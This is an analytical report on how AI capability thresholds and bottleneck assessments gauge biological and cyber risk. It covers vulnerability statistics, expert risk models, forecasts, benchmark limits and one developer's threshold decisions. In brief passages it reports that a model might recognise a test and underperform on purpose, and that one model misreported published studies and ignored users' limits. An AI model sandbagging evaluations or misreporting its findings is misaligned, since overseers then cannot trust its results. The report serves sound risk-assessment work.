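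Google counts far fewer exploited flaws than VulnCheck. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports 141 in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average therefore rose by two-thirds, from 10.6 to about 17.6. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google's growth figure as almost 100%, perhaps because it compares different periods. Google counts only flaws disclosed and exploited within the period, while VulnCheck's catalogue may include older flaws that attackers began to exploit this year. If so, the 1.4% figure is a ratio of two yearly counts, not the share of new flaws that attackers go on to exploit. Both counts show exploitation rising along with discovery.

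Flaws found by AI may be less useful to attackers than other flaws. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was, for now, helping vulnerability research more than exploitation. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) later found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 numbered flaws whose discovery it could attribute to Anthropic. At the general exploitation rate of 1.4%, the expected number is about six, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about 5% of the time. Many of these flaws are also recent, so attackers have had less time to use them.

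Neither count measures damage. Attackers can use one flaw once or against thousands of organisations, so twice as many exploited flaws could mean much more or much less than twice the harm.

### Finding flaws faster than people can check and fix them

The clearest bottleneck shift is on the defenders' side, from finding software flaws to patching them. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. By mid-May, according to a ProPublica investigation in Techdirt's *bug hunting* archive, the model was finding flaws at Microsoft faster than engineers could patch them, and a manager described "a mad dash" to close the gap. In April alone it found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint.

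Anthropic also reports flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software, and publishes a ledger of its findings. VulnCheck's review of the ledger counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Only about 4% of these flaws were therefore marked as fixed. VulnCheck also compared the ledger at two dates:

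| | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 | +11,813 |
| Findings made public | 2,736 | 7,349 | +4,613 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 | +1,668 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 | +15 |

The ledger recorded almost 800 new findings for every new fix, but that ratio exaggerates the maintainers' backlog. More than 80% of Anthropic's findings were not yet public, and Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches. VulnCheck counted 442 numbered flaws, about twice the number marked as fixed, which suggests the ledger lags behind the work. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

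In the data, a queue formed first at Anthropic and then among open-source maintainers. People working for Anthropic had to check each finding before reporting it, which the company acknowledged did not scale. In October it launched a scanning service for open-source projects that, according to VulnCheck, passes much of the checking to maintainers. This eased Anthropic's constraint but gave maintainers more to review.

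The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of the 34 published reports from the service. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, although Anthropic claims in its ledger that 94.2% of findings are genuine. One project is a small sample, but each wrong report still takes up a reviewer's time.

On 26 October curl began requiring people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, which lets more people help assess and fix them. According to KIberblick, more than 90% of submissions in recent years had been below high severity. The change may shorten the queue without any improvement in AI.

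### Whether a threshold would have given warning

If someone had set a threshold for scientific research a few years ago based on producing promising hypotheses, models would probably have crossed it by now, but drug discovery and experimental biology have not sped up to match. The threshold would have given early warning of an acceleration that the next constraint has so far held back. The scientists themselves say that constraint has lasted up to two years, and the evidence that it is easing comes mostly from work done on computers. In a dangerous field, developers could use such a delay to prepare, though they would also bear the burden of safeguards during it.

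In cybersecurity, a threshold tied to finding flaws would have given much less warning, because exploitation rose in the same year as discovery. It could also have missed part of the change. If Google is right, much of the rise in exploitation came from faster use of flaws that were already public, and a model can help with that without finding new ones. OpenAI's cyber threshold also covers exploitation.

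A general-uplift threshold would have counted the improvements in both fields, including those that had little effect on final output. The hours scientists saved and Anthropic's thousands of findings are both large gains at one stage. Counting such gains is useful to a developer worried that the bottleneck will shift, because help at an early stage becomes more valuable once a later stage gets easier.

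How often developers should reassess a bottleneck depends partly on how quickly it can shift. At Microsoft, the bottleneck moved from finding flaws to patching them within about six weeks of Glasswing's launch. The laboratory trial of novices took more than a year to organise and run. A developer who used such a trial to show that a later stage still held people back could be relying on a constraint that had already eased.

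Harm pathways differ from these fields in ways that could prolong or shorten the next constraint. Microsoft and curl could reassign staff, change their rules openly and ask others for help, which a secret group cannot easily do. Governments also try to keep some constraints on weapons development tight, whereas nobody wants software patches to be slow. But laboratories and companies spend heavily to ease their own bottlenecks, and the resulting tools can change which resources are scarce for everyone.

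Developers can use lawful work as an early indicator because, although they cannot see a queue forming on a secret harm pathway, they can see whether legitimate researchers who face a similar constraint are getting through it faster. They would need to track completed experiments, costs and waiting times as well as hours saved, because a scientist can save seven hours a week and still wait months for a result.

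## Expert estimates: from removed barriers to risk

Lawful research can show that a barrier is weakening, but not how much more likely this makes a catastrophe. Nobody can measure that directly, so analysts rely on structured expert judgement. They split the question into parts, ask experts for a number and a range for each, and combine the answers. One of the few detailed attempts is *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a GovAI report by one of the researchers behind the Active Site trial.

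The report covers one scenario, in which a lone attacker deliberately causes an epidemic. It counts a group of up to five people as a lone attacker, as long as no state or terrorist organisation directs them. It defines an epidemic as an infectious outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

### Three barriers, each with a threshold

Righetti names three barriers that make such attacks very unlikely today, and gives each one a capability threshold that a study could test.

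| Barrier | What a study would have to find |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of suitable pathogens | Most members of an expert panel judge that a threat designed by a test team would probably be comparable to COVID-19 |
| Laboratory skill | AI enables 10 percentage points more science graduates to complete a full piece of laboratory work within three months |
| Operational planning | Science graduates with AI write plans that an expert panel scores at 7 out of 9 on average |

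The laboratory threshold combines the two approaches to setting thresholds. It names a barrier, as a bottleneck threshold does, but a model crosses it by providing a stated amount of uplift, without having to replace a specialist. Righetti estimates that about 1% of science graduates could do the work without this help, so crossing the threshold would raise the figure to about 11%. Righetti links this change to a large rise in risk, even though the barrier would still stop almost nine in ten graduates.

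A figure of 10 percentage points is easier to apply than a word like "significant", but still hard to measure. Righetti describes a trial with 100 graduates, in which the control group can use the internet and AI models no better than those of 2023. If the two groups were equal in size and the true success rates were 1% and 11%, the trial would have only about a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Righetti's definition also assumes a second team could replicate the result.

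### What drives the estimate

The experts Righetti interviewed mostly rejected the idea of a single decisive barrier. Many compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, so an attack succeeds only if it gets through all of them. Righetti therefore estimates what happens when AI helps with more than one barrier at once.

The model multiplies six estimates, most of them made separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, other science graduates, and everyone else:

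expected deaths per year = (people with the means) × (share able to do the laboratory work) × (share of those who would succeed in practice) × (share who would try that year) × (chance that an attack becomes an epidemic) × (deaths if it does)

If AI crosses the laboratory and planning thresholds and nobody adds safeguards, the estimated yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). If the judgements behind them are sound, these intervals should contain the true value nine times out of ten. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). These are averages, so most years would have no deaths and a rare year would have a great many. If AI also crossed the threshold for knowledge of pathogens, expected deaths would reach about 50,000 a year (3,000 to 984,000).

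The estimates before and after use the same uncertain inputs, such as how many people would attempt an attack, so the wide overlap between their intervals does not put the increase in doubt. Righetti puts the increase from the first two thresholds at about one percentage point, with a range of 0.1 to 10.

Most of that increase comes from changes to two inputs. Righetti raises the share of people in all three groups who can do the laboratory work, and doubles the share of graduates who would try in a given year, assuming that people are more willing to attempt something they expect to succeed at. Righetti leaves the chance of succeeding in practice unchanged, even though the scenario includes help with planning.

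Righetti explains this by assuming that two effects roughly cancel. Without AI, the few graduates who could do the laboratory work are unusually able, so they would probably plan well too. With AI, less able people also get through the laboratory stage, and they need the planning help to do equally well at the next stage.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that out of 100 people, only one, who is skilled, passes stage A, and that person has a 0.6 chance at stage B. A model then gets ten of the less skilled people through A, each with a 0.2 chance at B. The expected number of successes rises from 0.6 to 2.6. If the model also raises their chance at B to 0.6, the number rises to 6.6. Help with B accounts for four of the six extra successes, but a developer who compared only the average chance at B before and after would conclude that this help had no effect, because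 the average is 0.6 both times.

Changing one input at a time has a much smaller effect than changing several together. When Righetti raises only the graduates' laboratory success, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year because "other bottlenecks limit the total effect", although these bottlenecks shrink the gain rather than cap it, since the estimate multiplies its inputs. When only the graduates' willingness to try rises, to one in a million a year, expected deaths stay below 33,000. Raising both gives more than 100,000. Willingness therefore strongly affects the estimate, but no capability threshold measures it, and an AI model's reputation could affect it as much as the model's ability does.

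Attackers also have limited patience, which the three barriers leave out. Righetti assumes that each time the necessary effort doubles, half of the remaining attackers give up. The evidence for this includes past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters, with a rough check against how people give up on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. Since most beginners would stop within a few months, a model would have to help them succeed quickly to change the total much.

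### Eleven reviewers and their disagreements

Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate forecasts, reviewed the model in March and April 2025. One of the experts was Kathleen Vogel, who studied the former Soviet facility in Kazakhstan. The reviewers read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, gave a range for each input, and then made an overall estimate that could differ from the model's. They could revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's responses.

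The table gives medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | Without the AI help | With laboratory and planning help |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02%–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15%–13%) |
| Yearly probability, all 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01%–1%) | 0.6% (0.1%–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths, all 11 reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |
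| Expected deaths, six experts only | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

The reviewers' medians are close to Righetti's, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems. Righetti chose the reviewers by convenience, while trying to include different views, and acknowledges that seeing the draft may have anchored them to its conclusions. For several inputs, individual reviewers' ranges do not overlap.

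The last row of the table is also hard to reconcile with the main result. The six experts' median estimate of expected deaths rises by less than half, while their median probability of an epidemic triples, from 0.2% to 0.6%. Medians for different questions can come from different people, so they need not be consistent with each other, and in a group of six, one changed answer can shift a median noticeably.

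The reviewers disagreed partly about which constraint matters most. One doubted that AI could solve a lone attacker's technical problems, while another expected AI to have a stronger effect than most people believe. A third thought that the cost of resources would limit any increase. Another found success in practice and success in the laboratory too intertwined to separate.

A median does not show these differences. Two reviewers can both estimate 0.6% for opposite reasons. A developer who wants to name a bottleneck needs to know those reasons, but one with a general-uplift threshold can use the median without them.

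### How two forecasts turned out

Forecasts of what AI models will be able to do can be tested within a few years, but nobody can yet check an estimate of catastrophic risk. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems.

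The median respondent did not expect models to do that until after 2030. But according to the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. A developer who planned safeguards around the forecast would have been at least five years late. Models had probably also reached a second level in the survey, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

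On this evidence, experts can badly overestimate how long a barrier will last. But that barrier was performance on a test, and the same institute's forecasts of the Active Site trial erred in the opposite direction. The median forecast among 77 forecasters was that 12% of novices with only the internet would complete the core tasks, compared with 27% of those who also had AI. Hong and colleagues found that 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the AI group did. Shortening every forecast would therefore correct the late predictions of when models would match the virologists, but not the overestimate of how much models of that period would help beginners in the lab.

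Subject expertise did not obviously make forecasts more accurate. The 17 virologists had the least accurate medians, 30% and 40%, while the superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%, although the differences between groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. The virologists predicted uplift about as well as the superforecasters did, with medians implying a gain of 10 percentage points against the superforecasters' 8. The virologists' main mistake was to expect far too many beginners in both groups to succeed, perhaps because people who do the work every day find it hard to imagine how beginners fail.

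The second survey also casts doubt on the 1.5% estimate, which implied that the risk would rise fivefold from 0.3% once models matched the virologists. The Forecasting Research Institute ran this survey after that had happened, yet the median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was also 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after learning the trial's results. The comparison is not exact, because the two surveys had different participants and defined the outbreak slightly differently. Some forecasters may not have known about the test result, and others may have been reassured by the safeguards that companies had added.

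Laboratory uplift raises risk less in the forecasters' estimates than in Righetti's model. The forecasters linked a five-fold uplift to a rough doubling of risk, from 0.3% to 0.7%, for a repeat trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. Righetti's model produces a seven-fold increase from a gain of only 10 percentage points, but it also includes help with planning, greater willingness to try, and a complete piece of laboratory work instead of separate tasks. This difference would be expected if removing one barrier matters much less than removing two, but the definitions differ too much for a firm conclusion.

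The same forecasters expect the laboratory barrier to last. They predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the original participants, so this forecast could also underestimate progress, though only another trial can show whether it does.

### Why the final number is hard to check

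Even decades of experience would barely test an estimate of the yearly risk. If the true probability were 1.0% a year, the chance of no such epidemic in 20 years would be 82%, compared with 97% if it were 0.15%. Twenty years without one would therefore favor the lower figure only slightly.

The inputs are also uncertain. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024) found existing studies of the subject "nascent, often speculative in nature", or limited in their methods and transparency. Righetti's figure of 1% for graduates' laboratory success is one example of this uncertainty. An earlier panel of experts had put novices between 0% and 5%, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey implied about 1%, and a calculation from error rates in other technical work gave about 0.02%. Righetti chose a range of 0.1% to 4%, a 40-fold difference.

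These uncertainties grow as the model multiplies the estimates together. The reviewers' typical range covers about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the probability of an epidemic, and three for expected deaths. Righetti also warned the reviewers that multiplying several stages tends to give figures that are too low, because people forget that anyone who passes a difficult stage is probably skilled and determined. This was one reason for also asking them for an overall estimate.

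Estimates can also depend on who is on the panel. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Williams describes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, superforecasters generally gave lower figures for catastrophic biological risk than biorisk experts did. Without outcomes to compare, nobody can say which group was right. The superforecasters' good record on geopolitical questions may not carry over to events that have never happened. Experts who use similar methods can also disagree about the risk. Righetti notes that two scholars of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, reached very different conclusions from similar models.

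### The case for estimating anyway

Righetti accepts that some of this uncertainty may never go away, but argues that companies and governments have to decide anyway. A developer who releases an AI model without extra safeguards is assuming that the added risk is acceptable. Writing the assumptions down lets other people see which ones the decision depends on. Righetti's model is online, and readers can enter their own figures.

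The success rate without AI in the Active Site trial is well above Righetti's 1% figure for graduates. The trial covered less of the work, so it does not refute that figure. But a reader who thinks 1% is too low can change it and see how much the result changes. If a developer had only described the risk as "low", a reader could not tell from the trial what to revise.

The exercise also shows where better evidence would be most useful. Righetti considers the evidence fairly strong on the number of potential actors and the severity of epidemics, but weak on how many people would attempt an attack and whether a pathogen would spread. More laboratory trials would not reduce the last two uncertainties.

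How precise an estimate needs to be depends on the decision. A company considering a cheap safeguard may not need to know whether the yearly risk would rise to 0.6% or 1.0%, because either would justify the cost. The difference could matter a great deal if the company were instead deciding whether to withhold a model that would help medical research. Righetti concludes that the risk warrants targeted safeguards and "action, but not overreaction".

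Experts can also estimate how a limit on models compares with measures elsewhere on the pathway. In the Forecasting Research Institute's first study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to do the laboratory work. With protections against misuse of the models and compulsory screening by DNA suppliers, the estimate fell to 0.4%, close to the original baseline. The models would be equally capable in both cases, so a capability threshold alone would not reflect the difference in risk.

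The model's assumptions are stated openly but may be inaccurate, and a figure such as 0.15% can look more precise than the evidence behind it. The figures also apply only to lone attackers, so Righetti's model cannot show whether Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is in the right place. For well-resourced teams, analysts would have to estimate how many groups have the money and the intent, and how often the lack of a specialist stops them, rather than start from a population of millions of graduates.

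## Test results: deciding whether a bottleneck has been removed

A panel of experts can take months to produce an estimate, but a developer usually has days or weeks to decide whether a finished model has crossed a threshold. Developers therefore rely mostly on tests of the model itself, along with a few short exercises in which people use it.

### Three kinds of assessment

The Frontier Model Forum divides these tests into three kinds. The kind that requires the fewest resources is a relative capability assessment, which compares a new model with one the developer has already assessed. It mostly uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that a computer can mark. The developer can clear the new model if it is less capable across the board than a model that was safe without safeguards, or if it is about as capable as a model that was safe with certain safeguards and will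 have those same safeguards.

General scores are harder to use to clear a model that outscores its predecessors. A modest improvement may not matter if the model is far from a threshold, but if it is close, the developer cannot tell how much danger a few extra points represent. General scores can also miss a new kind of ability, such as interpreting images from a laboratory.

If the comparison is inconclusive, the developer does a bottleneck assessment. If the model lacks an ability that the experts listed as necessary, it needs no further testing. If it has all of them, the developer can add safeguards as a precaution or run a threat simulation. The Active Site trial was close to a threat simulation, but it kept its tasks separate.

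The Forum presents this order as a guide, and developers may run the assessments in parallel or return to an earlier one. For example, a threat simulation can improve a bottleneck assessment by showing what score on the cheaper test corresponds to success at the more realistic task.

All three kinds depend on getting the model to perform as well as it can. A model that refuses dangerous questions can appear to lack knowledge it has, so developers test versions with much of the safety training removed. A model might also recognise a test and underperform. Anterola and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why Claude Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's uplift trials, though the trials were small enough that chance could explain the difference.

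### What a missing ability proves

Bottleneck assessment relies on the product rule. Suppose an actor must pass stage A and has a 1% chance of doing so unaided. If a model gives no help with A, the actor's overall chance of success cannot rise above 1%, even if the model makes every other stage certain. A developer who knows that A is indispensable can therefore test A alone and clear the model if it gives no help there. If the model does help with A, the developer can conclude much less, because the actor may still fail at another stage.

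This reasoning fails if experts have identified the wrong bottleneck. Suppose they believe that step A stops nearly everyone, but the actor has a 60% chance of completing step A and only a 2% chance of completing step B. A model that doesn't help with A but raises the chance of completing B to 40% would look harmless in a test of A, although it increases overall success from 1.2% to 24%. The Forum's example is thinking up a novel biological threat, which experts agree is a bottleneck. A model that is bad at this may still help in ways nobody has tested. Brent and McKelvey similarly criticize assessments that treat tacit knowledge as the barrier.

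Another tool may also supply what the model lacks. A model can fail a test with today's software and pass it with software released next year. The Forum suggests leaving a margin for such improvements or giving each result an expiry date. Two models can fill each other's gaps if one produces good ideas but gets the details wrong and the other gets the details right but produces poor ideas. Each developer could then honestly report that its own model does not remove the bottleneck. Testing combinations would catch this, but ten leading models make 45 pairs, and most developers cannot test a competitor's model without its safeguards.

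The last difficulty is choosing the level of performance at which a bottleneck counts as removed. Developers often use expert performance, so if novices with the model do much worse than experts, the developer concludes that the bottleneck remains. The Forum acknowledges that this assumes novices pose little risk until they approach expert level. That assumption may be wrong. If experts pass stage A 90% of the time, and a model raises novices' pass rate from 2% to 30%, the novices are still far below the experts, but 15 times as many of them pass.

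### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known test aimed at tacit knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio created with the Center for AI Safety. Its questions, many with images, cover problems that come up in laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI's o3 model matched a top team of virologists on the VCT by April 2025, years before most forecasters expected it.

Experts average only about 22% on the test, but in the version with this baseline, a question can have several correct answers and a partly right response earns nothing. If each question had five statements to judge, someone who judged each one correctly 74% of the time would get about 22% of the questions right, and someone who was right 90% of the time would get 59%. The gap between experts and models in the headline scores may therefore exaggerate how much more the models know.

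In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues put the top score at about 52%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, up from roughly 30% by GPT-4o in 2024. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had already reported higher scores in June, with 57% for Mythos Preview and 56% for Mythos 5. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported 58% for Mythos 5.1 on an updated version of the test.

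The update changed how the test runs on newer models and reversed the order of two of them. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% to Mythos 5's 56% on the old version, but 55% to Mythos 5's 59% on the new one. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. If that is right, the test can no longer separate the company's best models, even though they still get about four questions in ten wrong. Anthropic reported significant gains in chemistry and biology from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, but the VCT score fell by a point.

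The VCT measures whether a model can give the right advice about a problem that has already been described well. A beginner may not know which details to mention or photograph. The test also leaves out manual skill, combining many stages, and failures so new that nobody knows the right answer. For a novel weapon, the last of these could matter most.

The Active Site trial is the best evidence on how much these omissions matter. It started after o3 had matched the virologists, yet AI did not help its novices complete the core tasks more often. A model's high score on the VCT evidently does not mean that beginners can do the work with its help.

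The test was more useful when models failed it, because a developer could then argue that they lacked something a novice would need. Leading models now all exceed the expert average, so the test can no longer support that argument for any of them. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat expert-level performance on the test as a precondition for crossing their proposed threshold, and say that it does not function as a trigger.

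Developers have nevertheless relied heavily on such tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* found that automatically marked questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The VCT was among the three most common. These tests are popular partly because they allow comparisons between companies and over time, which one-off exercises with experts do not.

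### Precaution at the lower threshold

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not know whether the model had crossed its threshold for helping novices with known weapons. It applied the stronger safeguards anyway as "a precautionary decision", because the model's improving test results meant that it could no longer rule the danger out. That August, OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5 as meeting its "High" threshold, although it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met it. In November, Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro as below its own threshold, according to Anterola and colleagues.

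Anthropic has since made this caution its default for the threshold, now called CB-1. Mythos 5 did so well in the company's exercises with experts that Anthropic would classify it as CB-1 "without compelling evidence to the contrary". A developer following this rule has to act unless it can show that a novice would fail.

Anthropic accepted in the April 2026 system card that Claude Opus 4.7, like many other models, met the old wording of the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons, if that wording was read literally. The company still concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. It said it would probably revise the wording, and did so in May. Anterola and colleagues infer that Anthropic considered the old wording a poor proxy for the risk.

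Anthropic was open about the mismatch, but outsiders can't rely on a threshold if the company that set it reinterprets the wording after testing.

### Mythos 5 and the novel-weapons threshold

Mythos 5 was the first hard case under the new wording. It is the same model as Fable 5 but has different safeguards. Fable 5 is for general use, while Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. In June, Anthropic treated the model as having crossed CB-1 and judged that it had not crossed CB-2. It called the second judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models and placed the model near the CB-2 threshold.

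The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using AI models and had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

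Anthropic interprets the non-specialists' taking the top two places as a sign that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage, at least on some tasks. Six teams are too few to be sure. This result would occur one time in five if all six teams were equally good, but it could also occur if specialists kept a modest advantage. No team worked without the model, so the exercise did not measure how large the specialists' advantage was without it. The exercise also did not test whether the plans would work, because nobody carried them out.

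Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with two specialist and three non-specialist teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Anthropic concludes that the non-specialists largely overcame the gap in expertise, and that the specialists kept a small edge because they noticed technical problems the model had missed. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

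However, Anthropic considers two weaknesses disqualifying. Mythos 5 recombined published knowledge well but seldom produced an idea that reviewers found new. It also had poor strategic judgement. It tended to accept whatever approach the user suggested, even after noticing a flaw, and it underestimated how errors build up over a long project. In a separate trial, five three-person teams used the model to plan hypothetical attacks, and every plan had at least one critical gap.

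Mythos 5.1 had the same weaknesses, and its testers found two more. It sometimes misreported what published studies had found, and it made plans that ignored the limits its users had given it. Experts scored its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biology experts' median score was 2, and nobody gave a 4. Two of the chemistry experts considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

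These weaknesses are good evidence that the model cannot replace a leading specialist by itself. But CB-2 concerns what a well-resourced team could do with the model, and a team of recent PhDs might supply some of the missing judgement. The crop exercise suggests this can happen, though its task was well covered by published research and required no secrecy. Anthropic also found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often. The evidence therefore does not show how much expertise a team needs before the model's mistakes stop being a barrier.

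*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. But it criticises how much that conclusion depends on a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten, with only three for chemical weapons. It also objects that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities, although the company had given outside groups access for other risks.

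The *Review* also suggests that one automated test, on analysing and designing biological sequences, may have understated the model's ability. The human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a computing allowance that the reviewers value at $50. They estimate that people received two to ten times the resources, but their figure of $150 to $250 an hour for a scientist's time implies six to fifteen times, before counting the model's computing equipment. A developer trying to rule out an ability should test whether a larger allowance raises the score, even though equal spending isn't necessarily the right standard.

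The human exercises could also understate what Mythos 5.1 can do. Most used an earlier version without the usual safety training, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were worse in that version. The company found similar weaknesses in the final model, so it kept its conclusion, though with somewhat less confidence.

### Safeguards without a crossing

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 but added protections against that risk as well. Fable 5 has the usual classifiers for known weapons and new ones that restrict advanced biological research. In Anthropic's own apps, an older, less capable model answers the requests that the new classifiers flag. Vetted scientists can apply for access to Mythos 5 without this restriction. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same division for the newest models, with Fable as the version for wider release.

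The next table compares four of Anthropic's decisions. The company treated all four models as having crossed CB-1.

| Model | Released (2026) | VCT, old version | VCT, new version | CB-2 | Extra biology safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | April | 50% | – | Not crossed | No |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June | 56% | 59% | Not crossed, but near the border | Yes |
| Opus 5 | July | 59% | 55% | Not crossed | No |
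| Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | September | – | 58% | Not crossed | Yes |

When Anthropic released Opus 5, it said the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, and in September it counted Opus 5 among its "weaker models". That is a plausible reason for treating the two models differently. But no published threshold separates them, and the VCT scores do not explain the decision, so an outsider could not have predicted which model would get the extra safeguards.

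The extra protections for Mythos 5 also covered only part of the risk, because Anthropic restricted what ordinary users could do but kept its existing security controls for the model's weights. It thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined effort could have "a significant chance" of getting the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, but it does not believe such states are prioritizing this. Under Anthropic's industry recommendations, crossing CB-2 would probably call for security that stops most such attempts, so the decision that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold mattered in practice.

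Even at the lower threshold, announcing a decision to apply safeguards protects people only if the developer then makes sure the safeguards are working. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, describes an eleven-month gap in the filters' coverage of chats with contractors, a much smaller group than the public.

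### One missing step

The decisions on CB-2 illustrate a general problem with thresholds that describe a completed weapon. A developer needs to find only one step where a model falls short to conclude that it has not crossed such a threshold, but needs evidence that a team could do the whole job to conclude that it has. Since nobody can ethically test the whole job, that evidence always has a gap, and a developer acting in good faith will tend to conclude "not crossed".

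If a model cannot do one step of a dangerous project, a developer can infer that the model does not remove the bottleneck, provided that the step is indispensable and the team has no other way to complete it. Uncertainty about those two conditions and errors in the tests bias this inference toward clearing dangerous models. Suppose a project requires five abilities, a model has all of them, and each test detects an ability 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, all five tests will be positive only 33% of the time. A developer who clears the model unless all five are positive will therefore wrongly clear it about two times in three.

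Anthropic had evidence that Mythos 5 could replace specialists on some tasks, and it thinks this may now be possible "in a few areas". However, it gave more weight to the model's weak ideas and poor judgement. It also could not check whether the model's biological designs would work, and it counted this as a further limitation. But untested designs might still work, so the lack of a test leaves the danger uncertain. Under an end-to-end threshold, that uncertainty favours release without the strictest safeguards.

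A series of positive results can also overstate the danger, because models generally do worse in real work than in short, well-defined tests, as Anthropic notes. A developer that declared CB-2 crossed whenever experts found a model useful would in effect be applying the wording that Anthropic abandoned.

### Intermediate warning levels

One proposed remedy is to keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them. Each level would depend on how far a model had eased a particular bottleneck, and the developer would state in advance which safeguards it would add at each level. The triggers would be observable, such as how quickly a team finishes a harmless task with the model or how often an expert has to correct it. Knowledge and practical work could have separate levels.

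A finding that non-specialists equal specialists on a research task is not enough to show that a model has crossed CB-2, but a warning level could be set at exactly that result. If a model reached it, the developer would have to add the promised safeguards or explain publicly why it had not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* supports acting early for a related reason, recommending a safety margin in thresholds because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly.

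If three positive results were enough for a warning in the example with five abilities, the developer would catch the dangerous model 94% of the time instead of 33%, but would also get more false alarms. If each test also falsely detects an ability the model lacks 5% of the time, a model with only three of the five abilities would set off the warning about 55% of the time, though it could not take anyone through the whole project. This may be acceptable if the response to a warning is mild, such as closer monitoring or a longer trial. It is harder to justify if a warning blocks biologists from useful research.

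A more basic objection to counting partial gains is that a warning level tied to the easier stages would be triggered constantly, even though, as Anterola and colleagues argue, large gains at those stages may barely change the real risk. Counting only gains at the bottleneck stages, as they propose for their own threshold, reduces false alarms but brings back the original problem that experts have to know which stages those are.

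Warning levels would also need better measurements than developers now have. Updating the VCT moved models' scores by three or four points, and the two crop exercises put different groups ahead. If a level depended on results like these, chance or a change of method could decide whether a model crossed it. Larger exercises would help but take longer. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 instead want developers to build new automated tests that target bottlenecks, which would be faster and less subjective. Such tests would still need checking against what people can actually do with a model.

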